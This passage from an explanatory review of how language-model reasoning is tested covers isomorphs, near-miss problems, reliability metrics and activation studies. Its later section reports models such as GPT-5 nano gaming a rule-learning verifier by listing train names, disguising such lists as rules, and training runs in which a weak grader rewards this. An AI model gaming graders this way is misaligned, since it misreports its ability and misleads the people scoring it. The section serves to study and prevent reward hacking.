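| 2 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 8 | 95% | 66% | 60% |
| 16 | 95% | 44% | 20% |

A score of 66% on eight versions can't be compared with 81% on four, since the same model could produce both. Each score is better compared with the model's score on the same number of attempts at one version. If the model solves a problem four times out of four in the same form about as often as it solves four different forms, changing the form has added little to the variation between repeated attempts.

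Pass^k is the chance that all of k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both for k = 3 from five attempts at each of 17 programming tasks. We can compute these estimates by checking every possible set of three attempts. If four of the five attempts at a task succeed, 4 of the 10 possible sets contain no failure, so pass^3 is 40%. Every set contains a success, so pass@3 is 100%. The same results can therefore look excellent or poor depending on which measure a tester reports.

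When *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* ran Qwen-3 8B twice with greedy decoding, only 2.2% of the individual outcomes changed. But because each problem had about seven wordings, those changes affected 11.6% of the problems, altering the estimate of how reliably the model could solve each one.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) applied this kind of scoring to questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

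Google DeepMind's test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three close variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) says the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. They can therefore have different answers and are a looser match than isomorphs. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

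The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% when they had to succeed only once in four tries. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The lowest score among the 18 models was 18.6%.

This drop is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. Faisal reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on single tries. If each answer had a separate 97.8% chance of being correct, all 16 would be correct in about 70% of families. Astra got all 16 right in 92.4% of them, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in a small number of families. This is better for users than errors scattered at random, because they may be able to learn which kinds of question to avoid.

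Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. So, as in the *ComplexityWorld* experiment, reading the picture was often the main obstacle.

Under the strict score, a model can fail a family either by answering a repeated prompt incorrectly or by failing a variant, and the 85.8% figure alone doesn't separate the two. The researchers also define a score for repeated attempts at a single prompt. Comparing it with the family score would show how much difference the variants make.

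The original prompts were limited to easy questions that at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got wrong at least once in four tries. This selection makes the test better at finding weaknesses, but models would probably be more reliable on a random sample of easy questions.

Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, although at least three out of four raters got each original prompt right. The best models scored higher on a single attempt. To compare the consistency of people and models, the same people would have to answer every variant several times, and they might well remember their earlier answers, which a model in a new session can't do.

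Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the test calculates its margins of error using a bootstrap with 10,000 draws that keeps each family of four prompts together. Resampling by family is right because the prompts in a family describe similar scenes, so a model tends to succeed or fail on them together. Treating the 544 prompts as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

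## Telling a shortcut from an added burden

Paired scores can show that presentation affects a model's answers, but a score may drop either because the new form removes a shortcut the model relied on or because it adds a burden. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the model's competence, so a tester needs further experiments to tell which one is correct.

### Rival explanations and their controls

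A drop in a model's score between two valid versions of a problem has at least seven possible causes. Each can be tested with a change that should shrink or close the gap if that cause is contributing.

| Possible cause of the drop | Control |
|---|---|
| A shortcut that relied on the old presentation | Change only the feature the shortcut would use, and keep everything else familiar. |
| Missing vocabulary or knowledge | Define the terms and supply the facts in both versions. |
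| Longer input | Pad the shorter version with neutral text until the lengths match. |
| Awkward tokens | Try other names or symbols, and ask the model to copy the text exactly. |
| Too little room to reason | Raise the token limit for both versions, and count unfinished attempts separately. |
| Misreading the task | Ask the model to restate the rules and goal, and grade the restatement. |
| Chance | Run each version several times. |

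The first control, unlike the rest, changes only the feature in question. If that change is enough to produce the drop in performance, the model probably relied on the feature.

An experiment by Beger and colleagues shows how two explanations can fit the same result. They had noticed models treating the numbers that stand for colours in grid puzzles as if the numbers had a meaning of their own. So they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 two public sets of these puzzles, first with the usual digits and then with a symbol in place of each digit, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in each of two runs.

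| Puzzle set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 and 80.8 | 63.2 and 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 and 23.5 | 16.8 and 13.5 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the drop on the first set, where the symbols lowered the score by about 14 points and repeated runs differed by about 4. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits, meaning that training had tuned it to that particular encoding.

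But digits differ from symbols in two ways. They have an order, which makes rules such as "return the second smallest number" possible. They are also the standard way of writing these puzzles, so a grid of punctuation marks may be harder for a model to read. To find out which difference matters, a tester could shuffle the digits 1 to 9 among the colours and leave 0 for the background. The grids would look as familiar as before, but rules based on numerical order would often fail. If GPT-5.2 still solved about 79% of the first set, the symbols were probably just harder to read. If it solved only about 65%, it was probably relying on which digit stood for which colour.

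Some of the burden can come from writing the answer rather than reading the question. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write logical proofs in a very small formal language. A program scored each proof twice, once strictly and once after repairing minor syntax errors. On one set of 300 problems, the repairs raised Grok-4's score from 36% to 48%, DeepSeek-R1's from 2% to 13%, and the best model's, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 67% to 72%. Grok-4 was behind GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 under strict scoring but slightly ahead of both after the repairs. The margins of error overlap, so the new order isn't certain either, but a tester who used only the strict scores could easily have mistaken syntax errors for poor reasoning.

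OpenAI's o3 sometimes returned an empty proof with a note that the problem was too complex. The checker counted these as syntax errors, although o3 had given up rather than written a malformed proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou kept their problems and the expected proofs to a few pages, so that models would be unlikely to fail for lack of tokens. Some of the easiest types of problem were also the largest, so length doesn't explain which problems were hard.

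Training a model on one task makes it easier to know what was in its training data. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to teach small language models to play tic-tac-toe. Their best model was 73% accurate when the prompt described the board in words and 44% accurate when the prompt showed it as a grid of text characters. Replacing X and O with random characters had a smaller effect. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models depended on the verbal description and had no understanding of the board that carried over between formats.

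That may be right, but a model reading the grid also has to work out which characters line up in a column. As with scrambled text, a tester could ask the model to write the board out in words before choosing a move. If it then played as well as it did from the original descriptions, reading the grid was the burden.

### Whether an added burden excuses a failure

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair". A machine may fail a test because it lacks the competence being tested, or because something superficial prevents it from showing that competence. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two related biases in how people judge language models. One is to overlook auxiliary factors that can impair a model's performance, and the other is to dismiss a model's method just because it differs from the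 human one.

For example, a strong chess player who has never learned to write down moves would do badly in a game played by post, but that wouldn't show that the player can't plan.

However, this argument could excuse any failure, since a tester can always imagine some extra demand, so it needs independent evidence that the demand was the obstacle. The best evidence is that the model improves when given help that removes the demand without supplying any of the solution. Beger and colleagues found a case close to this. When o3 worked from images of the grid puzzles, access to Python, which it often used to analyse the image, raised its accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%. When it worked from text, Python made almost no difference (77.1% without it and 75.6% with it). This suggests that seeing the grid was a large part of the difficulty with images.

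The rules that o3 stated support the same conclusion. With images and Python, it gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. But o3 still missed the intended rule on most of the picture puzzles, so difficulty in drawing the answer can't fully explain its errors.

The reply to Firestone's argument is that people who use a model care about how it handles the problem they have. If a delivery company has its routes only as maps, a model that can plan routes only from lists of streets is of little use to it. The model's competence is real, but it isn't general in the sense the company needs.

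Both sides seem right, because they are answering different questions. Testing a model with suitable help shows what it can do, while testing it without help shows how widely that ability is available. The argument about auxiliary demands supports the claim that a model has a competence, but it doesn't show that the competence is general. The reply also has a limit, since no solver can handle every form. It is reasonable to expect a model to handle the forms people use, such as maps, tables and ordinary prose, but less reasonable to expect it to read text written in a vertical zigzag.

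The proof study is a harder case, where the only extra demand is the task's length. In one proof, GPT-5.2 wrote that A15 follows from "A16 or A15". This is an elementary mistake, because A16 could be true and A15 false. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 that step on its own, it rejected it and gave the counterexample.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this with nine leading models. They took one faulty step from every proof that contained a logical error, which gave between 58 and 161 steps per model, and asked the model that had written each step whether it was valid. Every model rejected all its own faulty steps and rated the errors easy to spot. A model that always answered "no" would also have rejected every step, but it couldn't have produced the correct counterexamples that these models gave.

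The researchers' claim that a competent person would not make such elementary mistakes while writing a proof seems too strong. Students in Zhang and Norman's experiment with oranges and plates broke rules that they had just recited perfectly, which fits the view that planning overloads people's memory. Models might make mistakes for a different reason, since they can look back at every earlier line. Whatever the reason, a model's ability to recognize each wrong step in isolation doesn't help someone who asked for a valid proof and got an invalid one, although they could make use of it by asking the model to check each step separately.

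### Right answers on every version for the wrong reason

A shortcut doesn't always cause accuracy to drop when the problem changes form. In Jiang and Zhai's ordering task, one sentence about the end of the queue gives the answer in every version, so a model that relied on it could score 100% on all of them.

No number of further versions with the same clue would expose this shortcut. The tester has to change the problem so that the shortcut and the proper method give different answers. Here is one way:

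```
Original                      Altered

Amy is in front of Bob.       Amy is in front of Bob.
Bob is in front of Cal.       Eve is in front of Cal.
Cal is in front of Dan.       Cal is in front of Dan.

Is Amy in front of Dan?       Is Amy in front of Dan?
```

The answer to the original is yes. In the altered version, nothing connects Amy and Bob with the other three, so the answer can't be determined. Amy still appears only once, at the front, so the shortcut still gives yes. Every question, including the originals, would need "can't tell" as an option, because otherwise the option would reveal which questions had been altered.

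A tester could also keep the same sentences and ask which of two people in the middle is ahead. In a queue of five, the second and fourth people each appear in two comparisons, once in front of someone and once behind someone. The model then can't tell who is ahead from any single sentence and has to link several together.

A model can also succeed on every version by recognising a famous problem even when it is disguised. The proof study includes 70 problems based on graph colouring, which asks whether each node of a graph can be given one of three colours so that no two connected nodes share a colour. Arkoudas and Batzoglou generated random graphs for which this is impossible and translated them into logical formulas. They represented each node with three variables, one for each colour, and gave the variables arbitrary names such as A13, A14 and A15. The formulas didn't mention graphs or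 colours.

In over a dozen of these problems, Gemini 3.1 explicitly identified the formulas as an encoding of a colouring problem. In one, it worked out which variables belonged to which node and found four nodes that were all connected to one another. Four such nodes need four colours, so three are not enough. Gemini then began to derive the contradiction by going through the possible colours in turn.

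The researchers acknowledge that this raises a difficulty for anyone who uses abstract formulas to test reasoning independently of prior knowledge. They distinguish retrieving a memorised solution from reconstructing a hidden structure, and they count Gemini's achievement as reconstruction. They point out that when people recognise a familiar problem in disguise, we call it insight.

On the whole, this describes what Gemini did better than recall does. Gemini is very unlikely to have memorised formulas made from random graphs, so it had to find the nodes and connections itself. It relied on a known fact about four connected nodes, but it could use that fact only after translating the problem, which is the skill isomorphs are meant to test. Very few people in Gunzelmann and Blessing's experiment could describe how their puzzles were related.

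The result is still limited to a type of problem that Gemini already knew, so it doesn't show how Gemini would do on a structure that nobody has named or studied. Every model solved less than 40% of another type in the same set, where the contradiction comes from counting how many variables can be true across the whole problem. The researchers suggest that models recognise a hidden structure when it leaves visible patterns in the formulas, and that this kind of counting contradiction doesn't leave any.

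A tester can check whether a model has used the structure named in its answer by changing that structure slightly. Suppose the whole graph is four nodes, each connected to the other three, and we remove the connection between two of them. Those two can now share a colour, so three colours are enough. The formulas would look almost the same, but a model that had only matched them to a familiar impossible problem would still try to prove a contradiction.

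### Near-miss versions

The altered queue and the altered graph are near-miss versions, which look almost the same as the original but have a different structure and a different answer. Near-misses test whether a model changes its answer when the structure changes, while isomorphs test whether it keeps its answer when only the surface changes.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026) with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. The researchers changed a few words in each riddle so that it no longer needed a trick. In the altered version of this one, only five people take an egg, so one is left.

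Nine models answered every question ten times. A hundred adults each answered only six of the 60 riddles, three genuine and three altered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people, the average model and four individual models.

| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
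| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, though people find the altered ones easier. Looking for a trick that wasn't there caused 90.8% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles. A language model graded the answers, but it accepted unusual solutions that made sense, and its grades closely matched a person's on the 240 answers that both graded.

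To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, as we would expect if the remembered answer interfered. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Gemini still solved most of the altered ones, so knowing a riddle evidently doesn't force a model to misapply the answer.

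The comparison with people is fairer for the altered riddles than for the genuine ones. The researchers left out people's answers to riddles they already knew, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models could recite. The models also answered without an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them detect the changed words, just as reasoning tokens helped GPT-5.4 make far fewer mistakes about queues.

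The models might also have failed because they misread the task. A question phrased like a riddle and ending in "How is this possible?" suggests a trick. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting one may be sensible, given what most riddles are like, but argue that the models still didn't check whether the content called for it. A tester could tell the models that some of the questions have straightforward answers. If their scores then rose sharply, that would show that they could read the questions literally but didn't do so without being told.

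Kaixuan Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to competition mathematics in *MATH-Perturb* (2025). They took 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known set and made two new versions of each, one with a simple change that leaves the original method usable and one with a hard change that makes it fail. To illustrate, suppose we want the largest product of two whole numbers that sum to 10. We halve 10 and get 5 × 5 = 25. If the sum is 12 instead, the same method gives 6 × 6 = 36. If the sum is 11, the method fails because half of 11 isn't a whole number, and the answer is 5 × 6 = 30.

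Two older models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored about 16 and 13 percentage points lower, respectively, on the problems with hard changes than on the originals. Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes applied the method they had learned for the original problem without checking whether it still worked. This habit may not explain the whole drop, since a problem that requires a new method may also be harder. The clearest sign of the habit is a wrong answer that would have been right for the original problem.

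Near-misses and isomorphs are most useful together. The table assumes that the model solved the original problem.

| | Solves the near-miss | Gives the original answer to the near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Solves the isomorph** | The model probably responds to the structure, at least in the features the tester changed. | The model may have recognised the problem and recalled its answer, or used a shortcut that works on both the original and the isomorph. |
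| **Fails the isomorph** | The model notices changes of structure in a familiar form, so the new form may impose an added burden. | The model probably relied on the familiar presentation, although it may also have found the new one hard to read. |

A solver that changed its answer whenever anything in the problem changed would pass many near-misses but fail the isomorphs, so neither test is enough by itself. One pair of results is also weak evidence, because results vary between repeated runs. A model that gives a new wrong answer to the near-miss fits neither category, since it responded to the change but couldn't solve the resulting problem.

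### Evidence beyond the answers

A correct answer can come from more than one method, so researchers also look for evidence of the method used. The easiest way is to ask the model for its method, as Beger and colleagues did with the grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid for the test question.

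When o3 worked from text with Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. But people saw coloured pictures, so they had no code numbers to misuse. They might have found some of the same shortcuts in text.

A stated rule may also be a poor guide to what a model usually does. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, a wider review of comparisons between models and people, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer the model had already reached, or leave out what determined that answer.

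A stated rule is more convincing when it correctly predicts a new mistake. If a tester renumbers the colours and the model gives the specific wrong answer that the stated rule predicts, the model very likely used that rule.

Researchers can also look inside models whose parameters are public. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, May 2026) compared the activations of five models for texts about 18 concepts, such as ordering things or reasoning from an if-then rule. Each concept appeared in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a list of structured steps.

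A simple classifier trained to identify the concept from a model's activations for one form was right 33% to 60% of the time when tested on another form, depending on the model. Guessing would have been right 5.6% of the time. So the models represent something that these forms have in common, but a text's form affected the activations much more than its concept did.

Some forms were also closer to each other than others. Yuan and Su replaced the activations for the last token of a text with those from another form of the same concept, then checked whether the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. Putting English activations into a mathematical text left 65% to 73% of these tokens unchanged, compared with 16% to 22% for code.

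This is some evidence against the idea that models treat every notation as a separate subject. It doesn't establish that they solve problems the same way in each, because the texts already included their conclusions and the models had nothing to solve. The versions also weren't always isomorphs. The English example of if-then reasoning concludes that the ground is wet because it is raining, while the Python version defines a function that returns one value if another is true. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. Shah and colleagues add that such comparisons can depend on the researcher's choice of layer and similarity measure.

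*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) tries to trace what goes wrong inside a model when a new version of a problem changes the model's answer. The researchers changed names or the format of numbers in 677 school maths problems, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Mistral-7B solved the original but failed the new version 45.1% of the time, compared with 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

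These rates include only changes from right to wrong, so we can't tell how many answers changed from wrong to right. For number formats alone, Mistral's rate was 63.1%, so it got at most 36.9% of the reformatted problems right. A loss that large from such a small change is a reason to reread the answers and check that the grader accepts "5 dollars" as well as "5".

For 60 of each model's failures, Han and colleagues reran the new version of the problem, replacing its activations with those from the original, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two texts differed. This restored the correct answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. The disturbance seems to be concentrated enough in Llama for a replacement at one layer to stop it, but more spread out in the other two models. Attempts to repair the models were consistent with this difference, although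 even in Llama the best repair fixed only 12.2% of the failures.

Tracing a failure to a layer can help someone repair it, but doesn't show whether the new form of the problem removed a shortcut or added a burden. Activations from the original form carry information about its wording, so inserting them partly restores that form. If the model's original success depended on a shortcut, this could restore the shortcut too.

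Finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Nagar and Tan gave their tic-tac-toe models boards that could never occur in a real game. A classifier using the activations from any layer could perfectly separate these boards from legal ones. Yet the models still chose moves as if the boards were ordinary.

The same study found that activations clearly reflected whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, but only weakly reflected threats and symmetry. The models' moves were consistent with this. Rotating or flipping a tic-tac-toe board produces an isomorph, and the best moves rotate or flip with it. The models chose corresponding moves on such boards only about 57% of the time, whether or not they had trained on those positions. Some of the other choices may have been just as good, because a position can have several best moves. A fairer measure would count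 how often the models chose a best move on both boards.

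## Using isomorphs in graders and in training

In the tests described so far, each isomorph is a new question for the model. The program that grades the answer can also use isomorphs. This matters for training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce whatever the grader accepts, including shortcuts.

### Grading one answer twice

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, introduced a grading method called isomorphic perturbation testing. Each of their tasks describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that separates the two groups. Their smallest example has two trains with one car each:

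| Train | Its car | Colour of the car | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0 | Red | Eastbound |
| train1 | car1 | Blue | Westbound |

Here are two possible answers:

```
Rule:     eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

List:     eastbound(train0).        westbound(train1).
```

Under the rule, a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The list only repeats the labels.

The ordinary grader adds the model's answer to the facts and runs them as a program. An answer passes if it classifies every eastbound train as eastbound and no westbound train as eastbound. The grader can't compare the answer with a stored rule, because many differently written rules are equally correct.

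Isomorphic perturbation testing then gives every train and car a new name and grades the same answer again. In the example, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and their cars become c1 and c2. Colours and other attributes stay the same.

| Answer | With the original names | With the new names |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Passes, because train0 has a red car and train1 doesn't | Passes, because t1 has a red car and t2 doesn't |
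| List | Passes, because it calls train0 eastbound | Fails, because nothing in it makes t1 eastbound |

The new names have to be ones the model has never seen. If a program only swapped the names of two eastbound trains, an answer that just listed both names would still pass.

In this method, the model solves one version of a problem and the grader checks its answer against both, whereas in the usual test the model solves both versions. The model never reads the second version, so it can't find that version harder to read or make a slip on it. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second must depend on the names.

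The method works only when the answer can be applied to another problem, as a rule or a computer program can. Renaming the people in a queue wouldn't change whether "yes" was the right answer. The second check also doesn't show whether the model could have solved the renamed problem.

Some lists would pass both checks. A model could write that a train is eastbound if it has a short yellow car, or a red car with three wheels, or a long white car with a railing, using one description for each eastbound train. Renaming doesn't change these attributes, so it can't expose the list. A grader could try the answer on new trains, but it would also reject some reasonable rules. In the two-train example, "it has a car that isn't blue" fits the facts as well as "it has a red car", but the two rules give different answers for a train whose only car is green.

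### Which models gave lists

Each model answered 1,000 tasks once, 50 at each of 20 difficulty levels. Helff and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed after the renaming. They found shortcuts in OpenAI's GPT-5 family and in Olmo 3, an open family whose developers have published their training methods. They found none in the GPT-4 family or in Ministral 3, a family of small open models.

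GPT-5-mini gave 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts came from the easier half of the levels and 458 from the harder half. (The paper's table of results differs by one in three places, with 83, 41 and 459.)

These totals depend heavily on one model. GPT-5 nano, the smallest in its family, gave 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, while the full GPT-5 gave four. All 13 of Olmo's shortcuts came from one of the three Olmo models.

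Adding the shortcuts to the real rules gives the total that the ordinary grader alone would have reported. The table gives this total for the 250 hardest tasks.

| Model | Real rule | Shortcut | Score from the ordinary grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | less than 1% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The ordinary grader would have ranked these models in almost the wrong order, with GPT-5 nano first.

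Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic graders, which they believe the GPT-5 models went through and the GPT-4 models did not. But OpenAI hasn't published the details, and the two families differ in other ways, including how much they reason before answering. The Ministral models are a weak comparison because 39% to 53% of their answers, depending on the model, weren't valid rules and so couldn't count as shortcuts. The closest comparison is between Olmo 3 32B, which gave no shortcuts, and Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer and gave 13.

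Later results make the pattern less regular. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, from the same research group, covers 56 combinations of model and effort setting, and 30 of them produced no shortcuts. Those 30 include newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which found a real rule for 54% of the hardest tasks. More effort doesn't always produce more shortcuts. GPT-5 nano produced 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B produced 4, 57 and 11 at the same settings.

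### Whether the instructions ruled out lists

Helff and colleagues call the lists reward hacking, meaning that a model gets the reward without doing the task. Whether that is fair depends partly on the model's instructions.

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample prompt from this set of tasks. According to the prompt, the direction of a train is "to be determined from its composition". The model has to write a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.`, use only the terms provided, and aim for the shortest rule that works. The prompt doesn't expressly forbid naming individual trains or cars.

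The models gave two kinds of list. In one task, GPT-5-mini wrote `eastbound(train0).`, `eastbound(train1).` and so on up to train9, which broke the instructions because it isn't a rule of the required form. In another task, GPT-5 wrote a rule that makes a train eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars.

The researchers find GPT-5's version more worrying because it looks like a real rule, which suggests to them that training may reward models for hiding a shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires this form, so a model that had settled on a list would have to write it as a rule. GPT-5's rule uses a permitted term and separates the trains. It probably isn't the shortest rule, but a model that had failed to find a shorter one could still claim to have aimed for the shortest.

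Even so, most people would see that a list of names misses the point of the exercise. A tester could forbid names in the instructions and allow "I couldn't find a rule" as an answer. If the lists then disappeared, loose instructions would explain much of the result. The case for reward hacking would be much stronger if the models kept listing names.

### Training with each grader

Released models differ in more than their graders, so comparing them can't isolate the grader's effect. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train tasks. One copy got its reward from the ordinary grader and the other from the grader that renames the trains. Training was otherwise the same, and each run lasted about 500 steps.

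The researchers scored both copies with both graders throughout training. The two scores for the copy trained with the ordinary grader rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The difference stayed close to zero for the copy trained with the renaming grader.

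This is good evidence that a weak grader can produce the shortcut and that a better one can prevent it, but it comes from one small model, one family of tasks and one run with each grader. A difference near zero shows that the second copy didn't benefit from lists of names, but it doesn't show that the copy learned to find more real rules. The group has since made the renaming check the standard grading program for these tasks, according to AIML-TUDA's page *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, where anyone can grade a rule both ways.

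A weak grader doesn't always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write code, using either the three or so tests that come with each task or about a hundred stricter ones. The main experiment used five pairs of 400-step runs. The weaker tests rewarded wrong programs, but the share of such rewards was about the same early in training as later. On new tasks, models from the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

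One possible reason the results differ is that a list of names works on every train task, so a model can learn it once and reuse it. A wrong program that passes three weak tests usually works only on that task, so there is less of a general trick to learn. This is only a guess, because the models also differed in size and training length.

Developers can also look for faults in a grader before training with it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many unusual inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. For the train tasks, submitting a single list of names would have revealed the fault.

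### Training a model to be consistent

The renaming grader removes the reward for one shortcut. A more ambitious aim is to train a model to solve a problem equally well in any form.

Zhou and colleagues, who tested open models on altered maths problems, also tried to train this ability. If two problems differ only in their numbers, the same program should solve both, so they trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on school maths problems paired with Python programs that solve them. In one form of the training, variables such as `alice_books` replaced the names and numbers.

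The table shows the results for Llama with that form of training. The test had 1,121 original problems, with about six variants of each.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems right | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Variants right | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Gap | 14.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Original right, at least one variant wrong | 569 problems | 348 problems |
| Original wrong, at least one variant right | 157 problems | 74 problems |

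Llama's results became much more consistent, but the gap between originals and variants hardly changed. The same was true of Mistral. Some of the new consistency was repeated failure. In a separate count that rounded answers where necessary, the number of problems that Llama got wrong in every version rose from 20 to 48. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to fail in the same way each time, and call this "consistency without correctness".

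That conclusion seems too pessimistic, because the same figures imply that the share of problems Llama solved in every version rose from about 33% to 57%. Before training, Llama solved about 937 of the originals but got at least one variant wrong for 569 of them, which leaves about 368 solved in every version. After training, it solved about 989 and got at least one variant wrong for 348, which leaves about 641. The gap doesn't show this increase because it compares only averages.

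Part of the gap may also come from the variants themselves rather than from a failure to recognise the same structure. Changing the numbers can add a step. If 30 pupils travel in vans that seat 10, they need three vans, but with 32 pupils the division gives 3.2 and the solver has to round up to four. When the researchers rounded such answers automatically, the trained Llama's score on the variants rose from 74.6% to 83.1%. About 8% of the variants also had wrong official answers, although the researchers report that removing these made only a modest difference.

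But the improvement was narrow. When the trained Llama explained its solutions in words instead of writing programs, the number of problems it solved in their original form but got wrong in at least one variant fell only from 604 to 570. On a harder set of competition problems, training didn't make its programs more consistent, and its accuracy on the originals dropped slightly.

### Two ways of training on queues

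Jiang and Zhai also trained Qwen3.5-9B on their ordering task. They kept "in front of" and "behind" out of the training to test the model on words the training hadn't covered.

They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers. They trained the model on 45,600 examples with six other kinds of ordering, such as seniority and time of arrival. Some versions also presented matched pairs of problems, and one penalized the model for treating the two problems in a pair differently.

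They also used reinforcement learning, with 19 kinds of ordering. For each problem, the model gave four answers to each of four presentations, and every answer earned a reward:

```
reward = correct + ½ × bonus
bonus  = agreement − [q² + (1 − q)²],  or 0 if that is negative
```

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Agreement is the share of answers to the other three presentations that match this one, and q is the share of all 16 answers that are "yes". The part in square brackets is the agreement expected by chance, calculated the same way as for κ.

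Suppose the model says yes three times out of four on every presentation. For a yes, agreement is 75% and chance agreement is 62.5%, so the bonus is 0.125. A correct yes earns about 1.06 and a wrong one about 0.06. If the model says yes all 16 times, chance agreement is 100%, so it gets no bonus for always giving the same answer.

The table gives results, in percentages, on queues with "in front of" and "behind". The supervised row is from training on matched pairs without the penalty.

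| Model | Original right | Reworded right | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54.5 | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.2 | 75.1 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without this training | 81.4 | 72.9 | 72.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score to 100% on the kinds of ordering it was trained on, but made almost no difference on other kinds. Reinforcement learning brought the model level with one three times its size. Average invariance rose from 60.0% to 83.5% across twelve kinds of ordering not used in the reinforcement learning.

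The two methods used different data and different amounts of training, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning is better in general. The gains disappeared on long queues. The model was trained on queues of 16 to 128 people, and with 256 or more its answers to the two versions agreed less often than they would by chance.

It is unclear what the model learned. Reinforcement learning would have rewarded it equally for linking the comparisons together and for reading only the sentence about the end of the queue, and the bonus for agreement wouldn't have discouraged that shortcut.

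### When the training includes the test's own transformations

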